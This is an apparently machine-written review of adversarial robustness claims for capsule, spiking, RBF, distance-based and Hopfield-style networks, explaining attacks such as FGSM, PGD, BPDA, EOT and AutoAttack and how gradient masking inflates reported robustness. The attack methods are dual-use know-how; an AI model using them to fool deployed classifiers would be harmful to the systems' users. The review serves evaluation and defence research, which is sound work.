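# Robustness claims for capsule, spiking, binarized and other unconventional neural networks

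## How adversarial attacks work and how a network can seem robust without being so

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a machine learning model misclassifies it. In the best-known cases, a faint pattern added to a photograph makes an image classifier give a wrong label, often with high confidence. The standard remedy is adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples during training and teach the network to classify them correctly. This helps only partly, takes extra computing time, and reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary inputs.

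Since 2014 another line of work has looked for networks that resist adversarial examples because of how they are built. The candidates include units that respond to the distance from a stored point, networks with one-bit weights, spiking neurons that communicate in pulses, groups of neurons called capsules, and analog chips whose circuits add noise. Calling such a network inherently robust means claiming that, without any training against attacks, its units, architecture or hardware let it classify more inputs correctly under attack than a conventional network at the same size of perturbation. The claim covers every perturbation of that size, including those that no published attack has found.

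### What the attacker may do

A robustness figure means little without a statement of what the attacker can do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call this statement a threat model and divide it into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

An attacker may aim for any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). The main limit on the attacker is the perturbation budget, ε. Most work on images uses the ℓ∞ norm, under which the attacker may change every pixel value, but none by more than ε. Formally, x′ is an adversarial example for an input x with true label y if the network's label for x′ differs from y, ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, and x′ is a valid image. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, common budgets are 8/255 (about 0.031) for CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, and 0.3 for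 the handwritten digits of MNIST. Some studies use the ℓ2 norm instead, which limits the overall length of the perturbation and lets a few pixels change a lot.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Many papers instead report the attack success rate, usually as a share of the inputs that the network classified correctly before the attack. Under that definition, a network with 90% accuracy on clean inputs and a 40% attack success rate has a robust accuracy of 54%.

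Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the target. A white-box attacker knows the architecture and the weights and can compute gradients, which show how the output changes with each pixel. A transfer attacker builds adversarial examples on another network and applies them to the target, which often works because different networks tend to make the same mistakes. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, a 2016 paper, the attackers sent 800 queries to a digit classifier hosted by Amazon, trained a substitute on the answers, and built adversarial examples on the substitute with ε = 0.3. Amazon's model misclassified 96.19% of them. A query attacker uses no substitute and searches for adversarial examples using only the target's outputs.

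Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows everything except secrets that are easy to replace, such as fresh random numbers. This follows the rule in cryptography that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. A white-box attacker, who has this knowledge, can also run transfer and query attacks, so a white-box attack that does worse than either must be flawed.

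### The one-step attack and PGD

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a single weighted sum, w·x, to explain why tiny input changes can matter. If an attacker moves each of n inputs by ε in the direction of the sign of its weight, the sum grows by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. The effect therefore grows with the number of inputs even when ε stays fixed. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so at ε = 8/255 the sum can shift by about 96m.

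Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same trick to work. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes the loss L, which measures how wrong the network's answer is, computes its gradient with respect to the input, and takes one step of full size:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

θ stands for the network's weights. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, this single step produced error rates of 99.9% in a simple linear classifier and 89.4% in a deeper network.

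One step is a crude way to search, since the gradient at x may be a poor guide to the loss some distance away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

The step size is α, and Π clips the result back into the budget around the original x. The attack usually starts from a random point within the budget, and careful evaluators run it from several. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated PGD as an attempt to find the allowed perturbation with the highest loss. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They therefore conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better than PGD. Their adversarially trained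 CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against it.

The conjecture is reasonable for ordinary networks, whose gradients point somewhere useful. Unconventional networks often lack such gradients.

### Why a failed attack proves nothing

A network's true robust accuracy is the share of inputs for which no perturbation within the budget causes an error. An attack tests only a few of those perturbations. Any error it finds is real and can be checked, but it may miss others, so robust accuracy under any attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Only a proof that covers every allowed perturbation (certified robustness) gives a lower bound.

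Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, called the gap between apparent and true robustness "obscurity to an adversary". One defence they tested had won a competition by cleaning each image with a trained filter before classifying it. Their replication kept 75% accuracy on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, against a transfer attack built on the unfiltered classifier with a budget of 2/255. When they ran PGD through the filter and the classifier together, accuracy fell to 0%. The transfer attack had been weak because it was built without the filter, not because the filter made gradients hard to compute.

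Random noise is an even weaker test. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails on one random input in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. An attacker who searches for the failure may find it immediately.

### Gradient masking

Even when an evaluator attacks the whole network with PGD, the attack can fail because the gradients are absent, wrong or useless. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* introduced the term gradient masking for this. Its standard example is defensive distillation, a training method that flattens the network's response around each training point. FGSM failed when applied directly to the distilled network but succeeded when the perturbation was computed on an ordinary substitute network and transferred, which showed that the distilled network still had adversarial examples.

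*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) distinguished three forms of gradient masking that follow from a network's design and gave a way to overcome each. The study broke most of the defences it examined.

*Shattered gradients* arise when some operation has no derivative or a misleading one. For example, a unit might output 1 if w·x is above 0 and 0 otherwise, with w = (2, −1, 1). For the input x = (0.3, 0.2, 0.4), w·x = 0.6 − 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.8, so the output is 1. The output is constant on either side of the threshold, so its derivative at x is zero. PGD therefore computes a zero gradient for all three inputs and does not move, whatever the budget or number of steps, which makes the unit appear perfectly robust.

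The remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real network forward, including the step, but replaces the step with a smooth function when computing the gradient. The simplest replacement is the identity, whose derivative is 1. The gradient of the output with respect to x then becomes w, so to lower the output the attacker moves x along −sign(w) = (−1, 1, −1). With ε = 0.25 the new input is (0.05, 0.45, 0.15), which gives w·x = 0.1 − 0.45 + 0.15 = −0.2, and the output flips to 0.

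The unit has a little real robustness. A perturbation of size ε can lower w·x by at most ε(2 + 1 + 1) = 4ε, so no budget below 0.2 can flip the output. PGD gives the same result at these budgets as at larger ones, where the unit fails.

In a full network, the attacker replaces any layer that lacks a useful gradient with a smooth approximation on the backward pass, and keeps the true layer on the forward pass. Athalye and colleagues found that using the approximation on both passes made the attack much weaker or useless. The approximate gradient is slightly wrong at every step, so the attack often needs more steps. Rounding causes the same problem as the threshold, since its derivative is zero almost everywhere. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) warns that heavily quantized language models can look resistant to gradient attacks for this reason. Spiking neurons also apply a threshold, and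 the smooth "surrogate gradient" that researchers use to train spiking networks is a BPDA-style replacement.

*Stochastic gradients* come from networks that draw random numbers at test time. The attacker knows the distribution of the noise but not the next draw, and a gradient computed on one draw may fit only that draw. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over n draws r₁, …, rₙ:

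∇ₓ E[f(x, r)] ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₓ f(x, rᵢ)

PGD then follows the average. Uesato and colleagues used the same idea against a defence that randomly resized and padded each image before classification. The strongest attack that the defence's inventors had tried used a fixed set of 21 resizing patterns and reduced accuracy to 36%. Drawing new patterns at every step reduced it to about 1%.

*Vanishing or exploding gradients* occur in very deep computations, for example when a defence runs an optimization loop on each input before classifying it. Multiplying many derivatives together gives a number too small or too large to use. Athalye and colleagues suggest reparameterization for this case. If the loop g maps an input to a cleaned-up version of it, the attacker looks for a differentiable function h such that g(h(z)) = h(z) for all z, writes x = h(z), and searches over z. The attacker then doesn't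 need to differentiate through the loop.

Gradients can also vanish in the loss. The usual loss is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the true class. When p is very close to 1, the gradient shrinks toward zero, and computer arithmetic may round it to exactly zero. Multiplying any network's final scores by a large constant can cause this without changing its decisions. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested a CIFAR-10 model with this problem and 81.30% clean accuracy. Its accuracy was 79.67% under an improved PGD attack on the cross-entropy loss, but 41.16% when the same attack used a loss that ignores scaling.

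### Warning signs, and their limits

Masking leaves traces, and Athalye and colleagues listed five.

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an attack with many steps, which suggests that the longer attack is getting stuck.
- A transfer or query attack beats the white-box attack.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate, although it contains every perturbation that the smaller one does.
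- With an unlimited budget, the attack still fails on some inputs. This cannot be real: at ε = 0.5 an attacker can turn any image into uniform gray, and no classifier can then do better than guessing.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack found none.

The step unit above has several of these signs. PGD fails on it at every budget, yet about one in 190 random points within the budget of 0.25 flips the output.

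A network that shows any of the five signs of gradient masking needs to be tested with a better attack, but a network that shows none of them may still be masking its gradients. Researchers have commonly assumed that it is not. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) cites eight papers that made this assumption, one of them on spiking networks, and gives a counterexample. Parametric noise injection adds random noise to a network's weights, at a strength that the network learns during adversarial training. Its inventors had checked for the five signs and found none. Popovic and colleagues trained an image classifier with and without the noise on 100 ImageNet classes, at ε = 4/255. Under PGD with ten steps, the plain network kept 50.94% accuracy and the noisy one 60.60%. Under PGD with EOT, averaging 25 draws, the noisy network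 kept only 44.50%, so the noise had made it less robust than the plain network.

Their results also suggest why the list missed the problem. The noise weakened both attacks on the network, but PGD still beat FGSM, as it should. Three of the five signs compare one attack with another, so a defence that weakens all the evaluator's attacks about equally need not show any of them. The other two concern whether an attack improves with a larger or unlimited budget, and a weakened attack can still improve. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding EOT to the test, but concede that even this may miss some cases.

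Recent papers still look for signs of gradient masking by comparing attacks. *Fluently Lying* (2026), a study of a spiking object detector, argues against masking partly because transfer attacks were much less effective than white-box ones. It tried no query attacks and left the full standard test suite to future work. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) uses a better comparison, between PGD and SPSA, a query attack that estimates gradients by nudging the input in random directions. PGD was the stronger attack on every model except one built on the Laplace kernel, and that exception is clear evidence of masking. PGD's wins on the other models are weaker evidence against masking, because SPSA used only 16 or 32 random samples on images of 784 pixels and might well have lost even if masking had badly weakened PGD.

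### Adaptive attacks and AutoAttack

If no fixed list of attacks is enough, the evaluator has to study the particular network and work out what would defeat it. An adaptive attack is designed after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how the defence works and no limits except those of the threat model. Such attacks can use BPDA and EOT, but the smooth function, loss and number of draws depend on the target.

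By 2020 nearly all new defence papers included a self-described adaptive attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented all thirteen defences they examined, which came from leading conferences. Their attacks needed no new techniques and were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. The defences' designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without considering whether it suited their own. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

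What people can automate is a minimum standard. Croce and Hein proposed one in the same year, and AutoAttack, as they named it, has been the usual first test since. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an input as broken if any one of them succeeds:

- PGD on the cross-entropy loss, with a step size that adjusts itself. It starts at 2ε and halves when fewer than three quarters of recent steps have raised the loss, or when progress has stalled.
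- The same search on a loss that divides the lead of the true class by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so that rescaling the scores has no effect.
- FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
- The Square attack, which uses no gradients.

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses random search and needs only the network's output scores. It first adds vertical stripes, one pixel wide, to the image, each at the full perturbation budget ε. It then picks a square at a random position, sets each color channel in it to +ε or −ε relative to the original, and queries the network. It keeps the change only if the margin of the true class shrinks. The squares get smaller during the search. Because the attack uses no gradients, zero or misleading ones do not affect it.

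Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and by more than 30 for eight. One CIFAR-10 model with 93.52% clean accuracy had 89.48% accuracy after AutoAttack's first attack and 0.00% after the second. Judged by the first attack alone, it would have seemed one of the most robust networks known. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, by contrast, lost three points, from 47.04% to 44.04%. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, adopted AutoAttack as its standard evaluation. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the leaderboard covered more than 120 defences and listed the best known accuracy for each beside the AutoAttack figure.

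Croce and Hein did not intend AutoAttack as a definitive test, and it suits conventional networks better than unconventional ones. Three of its four attacks follow gradients, which may be zero on a network of thresholds or spikes unless the evaluator supplies a smooth replacement. In that case only the Square attack can be effective. On randomized networks, however, the Square attack is the weak one, because noise in the scores hides whether a change has helped. It left one randomized CIFAR-10 model with 78.61% accuracy at ε = 8/255, while PGD with averaged gradients left it with 48.81%. A spiking network on noisy analog hardware has both problems. *Auto-ART*, a literature review from April 2026, still lists gradient masking as an unsettled problem and finds no single procedure that handles deterministic networks, randomized networks, multimodal models and AI agents.

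## Radial basis function units and distance-based output layers, 2014 to 2026

The search for inherently robust networks started from Goodfellow and colleagues' 2014 hypothesis that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear. They also used linearity to explain why these examples transfer, since separately trained networks that are nearly linear tend to make the same mistakes. If the hypothesis is right, strongly nonlinear units should be harder to fool.

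### Radial basis function units

The unit that Goodfellow and colleagues tried was the radial basis function (RBF) unit, which responds to the distance between its input x and a learned point c, its centre:

φ(x) = exp(−β‖x − c‖²)

The output is 1 when x is at the centre and falls toward 0 as x moves away in any direction. The constant β sets how fast it falls.

If an attacker changes each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.25, the output of a linear unit whose weights have an average size of 0.1 can shift by 0.25 × 784 × 0.1 = 19.6. Doubling the change doubles the shift. For an RBF unit with β = 0.1 and an image that starts at its centre, the squared distance after the original change is 784 × 0.25² = 49, so the output drops from 1 to e^−4.9, or about 0.007. Doubling the change reduces it to about three billionths. The linear unit's output can therefore keep growing as inputs move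 away from the training data, while the RBF unit's output approaches zero.

An attacker can still fool an RBF network by pushing an image away from the correct centre until every unit's output is near zero, because the network still chooses the class with the largest output. This is consistent with the results of Goodfellow and colleagues, whose shallow RBF network was often fooled but had low confidence in its wrong answers. They called such networks naturally immune only in that sense. Robust accuracy counts a low-confidence error like any other, so low confidence helps only if the network may decline to answer.

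### Nearest-centre outputs and rejection

Habib Zadeh, Hosseini and Sra (2018), in *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited*, proposed a deep network that could decline to classify an input. They based its output layer on that of LeNet-5, a digit recognizer from 1998. LeNet-5's convolutional layers turn an image into a list of features f(x), and the network measures the squared distance from f(x) to one stored vector per class and picks the nearest. In the simplest version, its designers set the stored vectors by hand, as small black-and-white bitmaps of the characters. Later networks replaced this layer with a linear one, which was easier to train.

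A one-line rejection rule makes the network give no label if the distance to the nearest centre exceeds a threshold T. A threshold on an ordinary network's confidence works differently, because that confidence is low only near the border between two classes and can be very high far from all the training data.

The rejection rule matters more than it may seem, because a nearest-centre rule without it is an ordinary linear output layer in disguise. For features z and centres wₖ,

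‖z − wₖ‖² = ‖z‖² − 2wₖ·z + ‖wₖ‖²

The ‖z‖² term in the squared distance is the same for every class, so the nearest centre belongs to the class with the largest value of 2wₖ·z − ‖wₖ‖², which is a weighted sum plus a constant. The borders between classes are therefore flat, and some of the regions extend to infinity. Any extra robustness has to come from the threshold, from a separate distance measure or several centres for each class, or from different features and centres learned in training.

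Habib Zadeh and colleagues used a rejection threshold T and a learned distance measure for each class. Their training loss pulled each image toward the centre of its own class and penalized any wrong class closer than a margin λ. On MNIST the network reached 99.22% accuracy without rejection, against 99.06% for a convolutional network with the same layers and a standard output. They then set T so that accuracy on clean images, counting rejections as errors, fell to 98% or 95%.

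The attacks used the first 100 MNIST test images and standard methods from Foolbox, a software library, with its default settings. There was no fixed perturbation budget. The measures were how many of the nine wrong labels each attack could produce per image and how large the changes were. An attack counted as successful only if the network did not reject the result.

With noise added to the training images and the stricter threshold, an iterated version of FGSM produced 0.03 wrong labels per image, against 1.03 for the plain network. Without the noise, and with the looser threshold, it produced 3.93, but it needed changes over three times as large as on the plain network. The plain network's figure is suspicious, because an iterative attack with a sizable budget should be able to make an undefended digit classifier output nearly all nine wrong labels.

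None of these attacks was designed around the rejection rule. The untargeted ones lowered the score of the correct class, which tends to move an image away from its own centre and into the region that the network rejects. An attacker who knew the rule would pick a wrong class and shrink the distance to its centre until it fell below T. The closest attack in the study was L-BFGS, a targeted optimization attack, which often succeeded. Its root-mean-square pixel change was 0.116 on the noise-trained RBF network and 0.075 on a plain network trained with the same noise. Tightening the threshold did not increase the change needed, which was 0.108 at the stricter setting. The RBF network's remaining advantage is that the attack needed a perturbation about one and a half times as large, measured on 100 images. Habib Zadeh and colleagues add that many of the altered digits had started to look like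 the target digit, which would make some of the "errors" reasonable.

### Units built on the infinity norm

de Alfaro (2018), in *Neural Networks with Structural Resistance to Adversarial Attacks*, took up the linearity hypothesis more literally and changed every unit in the network. The new unit keeps the bell shape but measures distance by the single input that differs most from the centre:

φ(x) = exp(−maxᵢ (uᵢ(xᵢ − wᵢ))²)

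In the infinity-norm unit, the vector w is the centre, and each uᵢ sets how much input i matters. Because only the largest weighted difference counts, an attacker cannot increase the effect by adding up small changes across many pixels. In a conventional unit, the steepest possible response to a per-pixel change is the sum of the absolute weights, which grows with the number of inputs. For an ordinary RBF unit, it grows with the square root of that number. For the infinity-norm unit, it is about 0.86 times the largest uᵢ, however many inputs there are.

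This argument applies to a single unit. De Alfaro also derived a bound for whole networks, but it was of little use for comparing the robustness of different designs, because conventional networks trained to have bounds about as low as those of some infinity-norm networks still failed against FGSM.

Such units are hard to train because the exponential is almost flat far from the centre and the maximum passes a gradient to only one input. De Alfaro replaced both derivatives during training with substitutes called pseudo-derivatives. The one for e^(−z) is −1/√(1+z), which shrinks much more slowly than the true derivative. The one for the maximum gives every input some gradient, and more to inputs close to the largest. A network with three layers of 512 units and an output layer of ten reached 96.79% accuracy on MNIST with pseudo-derivatives, against 86.35% with true derivatives.

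De Alfaro then tested a slightly different arrangement of the same units, without adversarial training, at ε = 0.3. The PGD figures come from 5,000 test images, with 100 steps and 20 random starts.

| Accuracy on MNIST (%) | Clean | FGSM | Iterated FGSM | PGD | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional (ReLU) network | 98.62 | 1.98 | 0.06 | 67.40 | 79.36 |
| Infinity-norm network | 96.96 | 94.90 | 93.27 | 93.32 | 96.23 |

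The 93.32% accuracy in the bottom row is not reliable evidence of robustness, because the PGD attack was weak even against the conventional network in the row above, which is an easier target. PGD left that network with 67.40% accuracy, although a single FGSM step within the same budget had reduced it to 1.98%. A working PGD attack should do at least as much damage as FGSM. De Alfaro's version followed the raw gradient instead of its sign, and de Alfaro suggested that it therefore concentrated its changes on a few pixels.

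De Alfaro does not state whether the attacks used the true derivatives or the pseudo-derivatives, and the choice could greatly affect the results. True derivatives give the attacker the same nearly useless signal that made training fail. Pseudo-derivatives would work much like BPDA. A careful test would use both and add a query attack. He notes that the gradient near valid inputs "offers only limited information" about where adversarial examples are, which is close to a definition of gradient masking.

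### Training features to gather around centres

Researchers next kept conventional units and changed only the training loss, so that the features of each class would cluster around a centre far from the centres of other classes. The Max-Mahalanobis centre loss, which Pang and colleagues introduced in 2019, fixes well-separated centres in advance. It penalizes the distance between an image's features and the centre of its class, and the trained network assigns each image to the class with the nearest centre.

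Pang and colleagues evaluated their defence with standard attacks such as PGD on the cross-entropy loss. They computed the probabilities for this loss by taking the negative distance to each class's centre as that class's score and applying softmax. Tramèr and colleagues found these scores very abnormal, typically near 0 for the winning class and near −200 for the others.

Scores this far apart cause the vanishing cross-entropy gradient described earlier. Each wrong class gets a probability of about e^−200, or 10^−87, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero, so the attack has no gradient to follow even though the network is smooth. Dividing the scores by a large constant helped the attack a little, lowering accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 24% to 18%.

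Tramèr and colleagues then dropped the probabilities and attacked the decision rule itself. For each wrong class i in turn, they minimized

‖g(x′) − μᵢ‖²

where g(x′) stands for the features of the altered image and μᵢ for the centre of class i. The gradient of this loss with respect to the features is 2(g(x′) − μᵢ), which is largest when the features are far from the wrong centre, exactly where the gradient of cross-entropy vanishes. Accuracy fell below 0.5% at ε = 0.031. The weights, the budget and the way of computing gradients were all the same as before. The only important change was the quantity that the attacker tried to reduce.

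This also casts doubt on the deep-RBF results. Habib Zadeh and colleagues set the margin λ to 550 in most of their networks, so training pushed wrong classes to distances of several hundred. In some settings, they reported, the network's confidence on clean images was more than 10^100 times its confidence on successful adversarial examples. They presented this ratio as a sign of robustness, but scores that far apart also disable a cross-entropy attack.

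The prototype conformity loss (Mustafa and colleagues, 2019) learns the class centres during training instead of fixing them, pushes them apart, and applies similar constraints to hidden layers. *Deep Repulsive Prototypes for Adversarial Robustness* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2021) cites the originally reported robust accuracy of 42.6% on CIFAR-10, under PGD at 8/255, for the loss combined with adversarial training. That figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and it is still lower than the 45.8% the paper lists for adversarial training alone. Clean accuracy was 91.8% with the loss and 87.2% with adversarial training alone, so the loss seems to have helped clean accuracy more than robustness. The comparison is rough because the two networks had different architectures.

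Serban and colleagues themselves claimed much greater robustness for a related method. Before training, they ran an optimization to push the class centres apart, using a 100-dimensional output space for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. They then trained a small residual network, on clean images only, to place each image near its class centre. The network had 92.0% accuracy on clean images and 51.3% under PGD with 20 steps at 8/255, where the same network with standard training had 0%. With 100 steps, accuracy was 48.4%. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy was 20.5% with 20 steps.

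Serban and colleagues cited the failure of the Max-Mahalanobis loss but described no attack that aims directly at a wrong centre. They reported that a transfer attack did less damage than the white-box one, leaving 72.5% accuracy. They also argued that a method without random or non-differentiable parts should not mask gradients, but the Max-Mahalanobis network had no such parts either and still failed. Accuracy fell unusually slowly as the attack budget grew, keeping more than 60% of its value when the budget doubled to 16/255. They read this as resilience, but a weak attack would produce the same gentle slope. The reported 51.3% accuracy is hard to believe until someone tests the network with an attack aimed directly at a wrong centre.

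### Turning distance into a guarantee

Distances can also give a proof, which no choice of attack can undermine. Suppose a classifier stores example points for each class, called prototypes, and labels an input by the nearest one. (Some dense associative memories come to store similar prototypes.) Let the nearest prototype of the correct class lie at distance d⁺ from the input, and the nearest of any other class at d⁻. Moving the input by a distance r can increase d⁺ by at most r and reduce d⁻ by at most r. The label therefore can't change as long as

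r < (d⁻ − d⁺)/2

With d⁺ = 3 and d⁻ = 5, for instance, no perturbation shorter than 1 can cause an error.

In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), Khan, Gehring and Paaßen trace the certificate to work by Saralajew and colleagues in 2020, with tighter bounds from Voráček and Hein in 2022. These classifiers do well on MNIST, but raw pixel distance is a poor measure of whether photographs show similar things. For CIFAR-10, Voráček and Hein used LPIPS, a perceptual distance that compares a trained network's internal responses to images. They reported 80.3% accuracy on clean images and 40.5% certified accuracy. The guarantee covers changes that are small under LPIPS, so it isn't comparable with figures for changes of up to 8/255 per pixel.

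The more common solution is to put a deep network in front of the prototypes, and this breaks the proof. The guarantee then concerns distances between features, and a network may turn a minute change in the pixels into a large change in the features. Repairing it requires a limit on how much the network can stretch distances. A network φ has Lipschitz constant L if

‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖

for all inputs x and y. A pixel change of length r/L can then move the features by at most r, so a safe radius of r around the features becomes a safe radius of r/L around the image. In the example above, with L = 4, the guaranteed radius is 0.25.

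A small Lipschitz constant L does not show robustness by itself, because halving all the features halves both L and every distance to a prototype, which leaves the certified radius unchanged. The radius is also usually measured in ℓ2 distance. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation of ℓ2 length 1.74, so the certified radius must be at least that large to cover the standard ℓ∞ budget.

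Khan and colleagues encouraged a small L but did not enforce one. They added random noise to each training image to make a neighbour, and penalized the network whenever the distance between the two images' features exceeded L times the distance between the images, with L set to 0.032. They then froze the network and fitted a prototype classifier on its features, with one prototype per class, stored as an image.

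At the end of training, 25% of the sampled pairs on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 exceeded the limit, and the average stretch on CIFAR-10 was 0.081, two and a half times the target. These are averages over random directions, but the Lipschitz constant depends on the worst direction, which is the one an attacker looks for. Khan and colleagues therefore call their robustness empirical and claim no certificate.

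On MNIST, the combined model kept about 53% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.20, where every model without the Lipschitz penalty had fallen to nearly zero. The CIFAR-10 tests also included the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The average perturbation length needed was 0.194 both with and without the penalty, and the penalty lowered clean accuracy by 2.7 points. On Imagenette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes, the penalty lowered the prototype model's clean accuracy by 9 points, and the gain under the same attack was within the variation between runs.

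Khan and colleagues also report that the prototype layer without the penalty resisted attacks better than a linear layer or a support vector machine on the same frozen features. With one prototype per class, the prototype layer is itself a linear classifier on those features, so the advantage must come from its particular weights or from the attack. They used cross-entropy to attack the other two classifiers, but used the prototype classifier's own training loss to attack the prototype layer. They report no test of each model's adversarial examples on the others, which would have taken little compute and would have helped to separate the two explanations.

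Khan and colleagues ran PGD from one random start, with 40 steps on MNIST and 20 elsewhere, and left AutoAttack to future work. The MNIST gain is large enough that some of it may well survive stronger attacks. They also report that in preliminary experiments they mistakenly left the Lipschitz penalty in the loss that the attack was maximizing. The penalty worked against the attack and made the model look much more robust than it was.

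### Changing only the decision rule

In June 2026 Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, claimed that replacing the linear output layer with ℓ2 distances to class centres makes a network substantially more robust, even without adversarial training. The argument compares how much each kind of score changes, relative to its size, when an attacker shifts the features z by a vector e. For a linear score w·z, the relative change is

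‖e‖ |cos γ| / (‖z‖ |cos θ|)

where γ is the angle between e and w, and θ the angle between z and w. For a distance, the relative change is at most ‖e‖/‖z − w‖. In spaces with many dimensions most vectors are nearly perpendicular, so cos θ is close to zero and the first expression becomes large. Wang measured an average angle of 90.01° between features and the weight vectors of wrong classes in ResNet-50, a standard image network.

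But a relative change can be large just because the score started close to zero. If a score rises from 0.01 to 0.02 while the winning score is 10, it has doubled but the prediction is the same. The prediction depends on the gaps between scores, and by the algebra given earlier, nearest-centre and linear rules produce the same kind of border. Wang concedes that the effect of sensitivity on the final prediction remains an open question.

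The experiments also do not support the simple version of the claim. For one adversarially trained CIFAR-100 network, switching to plain distances raised accuracy under AutoAttack's cross-entropy attack by 4.6 points, but that attack uses the kind of loss that failed against the Max-Mahalanobis network. On one of the two most robust ImageNet models in the study, plain distances lowered robust accuracy from 58.3% to 55.1%.

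Wang's full method mixes long-term class centres with temporary ones computed from the original linear layer's predictions on the current batch of images. After brief adversarial fine-tuning of the output layers, it improved the robust accuracy of every adversarially trained model Wang tried, by 1.6 to 5.6 points on CIFAR-10, 0.4 to 1.8 on CIFAR-100 and 1.5 to 2.7 on ImageNet.

Wang recognized that ordinary gradient attacks would fail because the temporary centres depend on yes-or-no label choices, and built a special test. The test generates adversarial images on two stand-ins, the original linear layer and a smoothed version of the new one, and applies them to the real model. It then runs the Square attack directly on the real model. This evaluation is much better than most in this family, but the comparison is uneven. Wang attacked the original models directly with a white-box attack,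 but used gradient attacks on the modified ones only by transfer from the stand-ins. The smoothed stand-in also uses the approximation in both the forward and backward passes, which Athalye and colleagues had found to weaken attacks.

Wang also cut the attacks from 100 steps to 40 and tested on a quarter of the CIFAR images. At that size the smallest gain, 0.4 points, amounts to ten images. The larger gains could be real, but a direct attack only slightly stronger than the transferred one would erase most of them.

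## Dense associative memories and modern Hopfield networks, 2017 to 2026

Distance-based output layers compare an image's features with a stored centre for each class. An associative memory works in a similar way but stores whole patterns, and it recovers the one that a damaged or incomplete input most resembles. In 2017 the physicists Dmitry Krotov and John Hopfield claimed that one kind of associative memory, trained to read handwritten digits, resists adversarial examples.

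### Energy and recall

The classical model is the Hopfield network of 1982. It has N neurons, each with the value +1 or −1, so its state σ is a list of N signs. Each stored pattern ξₖ is a list of the same kind. Every state has an energy:

E(σ) = −½ Σₖ (ξₖ·σ)²

The overlap ξₖ·σ equals N when the state matches the pattern exactly and is close to 0 when the two are unrelated, so the energy is low near stored patterns. The network updates one neuron at a time, giving it whichever sign makes the energy lower. The energy never rises and the number of states is finite, so the process must stop at a stable state. In the textbook chapter *Memory as an Energy Landscape*, Dehghani (2026) notes that this state need not be a stored pattern. For example, the majority vote of three random patterns can also be stable.

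With random patterns, recall breaks down beyond about 0.14N of them. For images of 784 pixels that is about 110 patterns, while MNIST has 60,000 training images. Krotov and Hopfield (2016), in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, raised the limit by replacing the square with a steeper function:

E(σ) = −Σₖ F(ξₖ·σ), where F(x) = xⁿ for x ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise

The number of random patterns that the network can store grows roughly as N^(n−1), where n is the interaction power, because a steeper function makes the best match outweigh the others. If an input has 0.9 of the maximum overlap with one memory and 0.7 with another, the first contributes (0.9/0.7)ⁿ times as much to the energy as the second, which is about 1.7 times at n = 2 and about 1,900 times at n = 30. The output therefore depends on many memories at n = 2 but usually on only one at n = 30.

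To classify digits, Krotov and Hopfield added ten label neurons to the 784 pixel neurons. They held the pixels fixed, updated the labels once and took the label with the largest output. Gradient descent learned the 2,000 memories, so these were not copies of training images. As long as the labels contribute little to the overlap, this single update is equivalent to a network with one hidden layer, whose output for class a is

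g(Σₖ ξₖₐ f(ξₖ·v))

Here v is the image, ξₖₐ is the weight that connects memory k to class a, g is a squashing function, and f is the derivative of F. At n = 2, f is a rectified linear unit (ReLU) up to a constant factor, so the memory is an ordinary network of the kind that adversarial examples fool.

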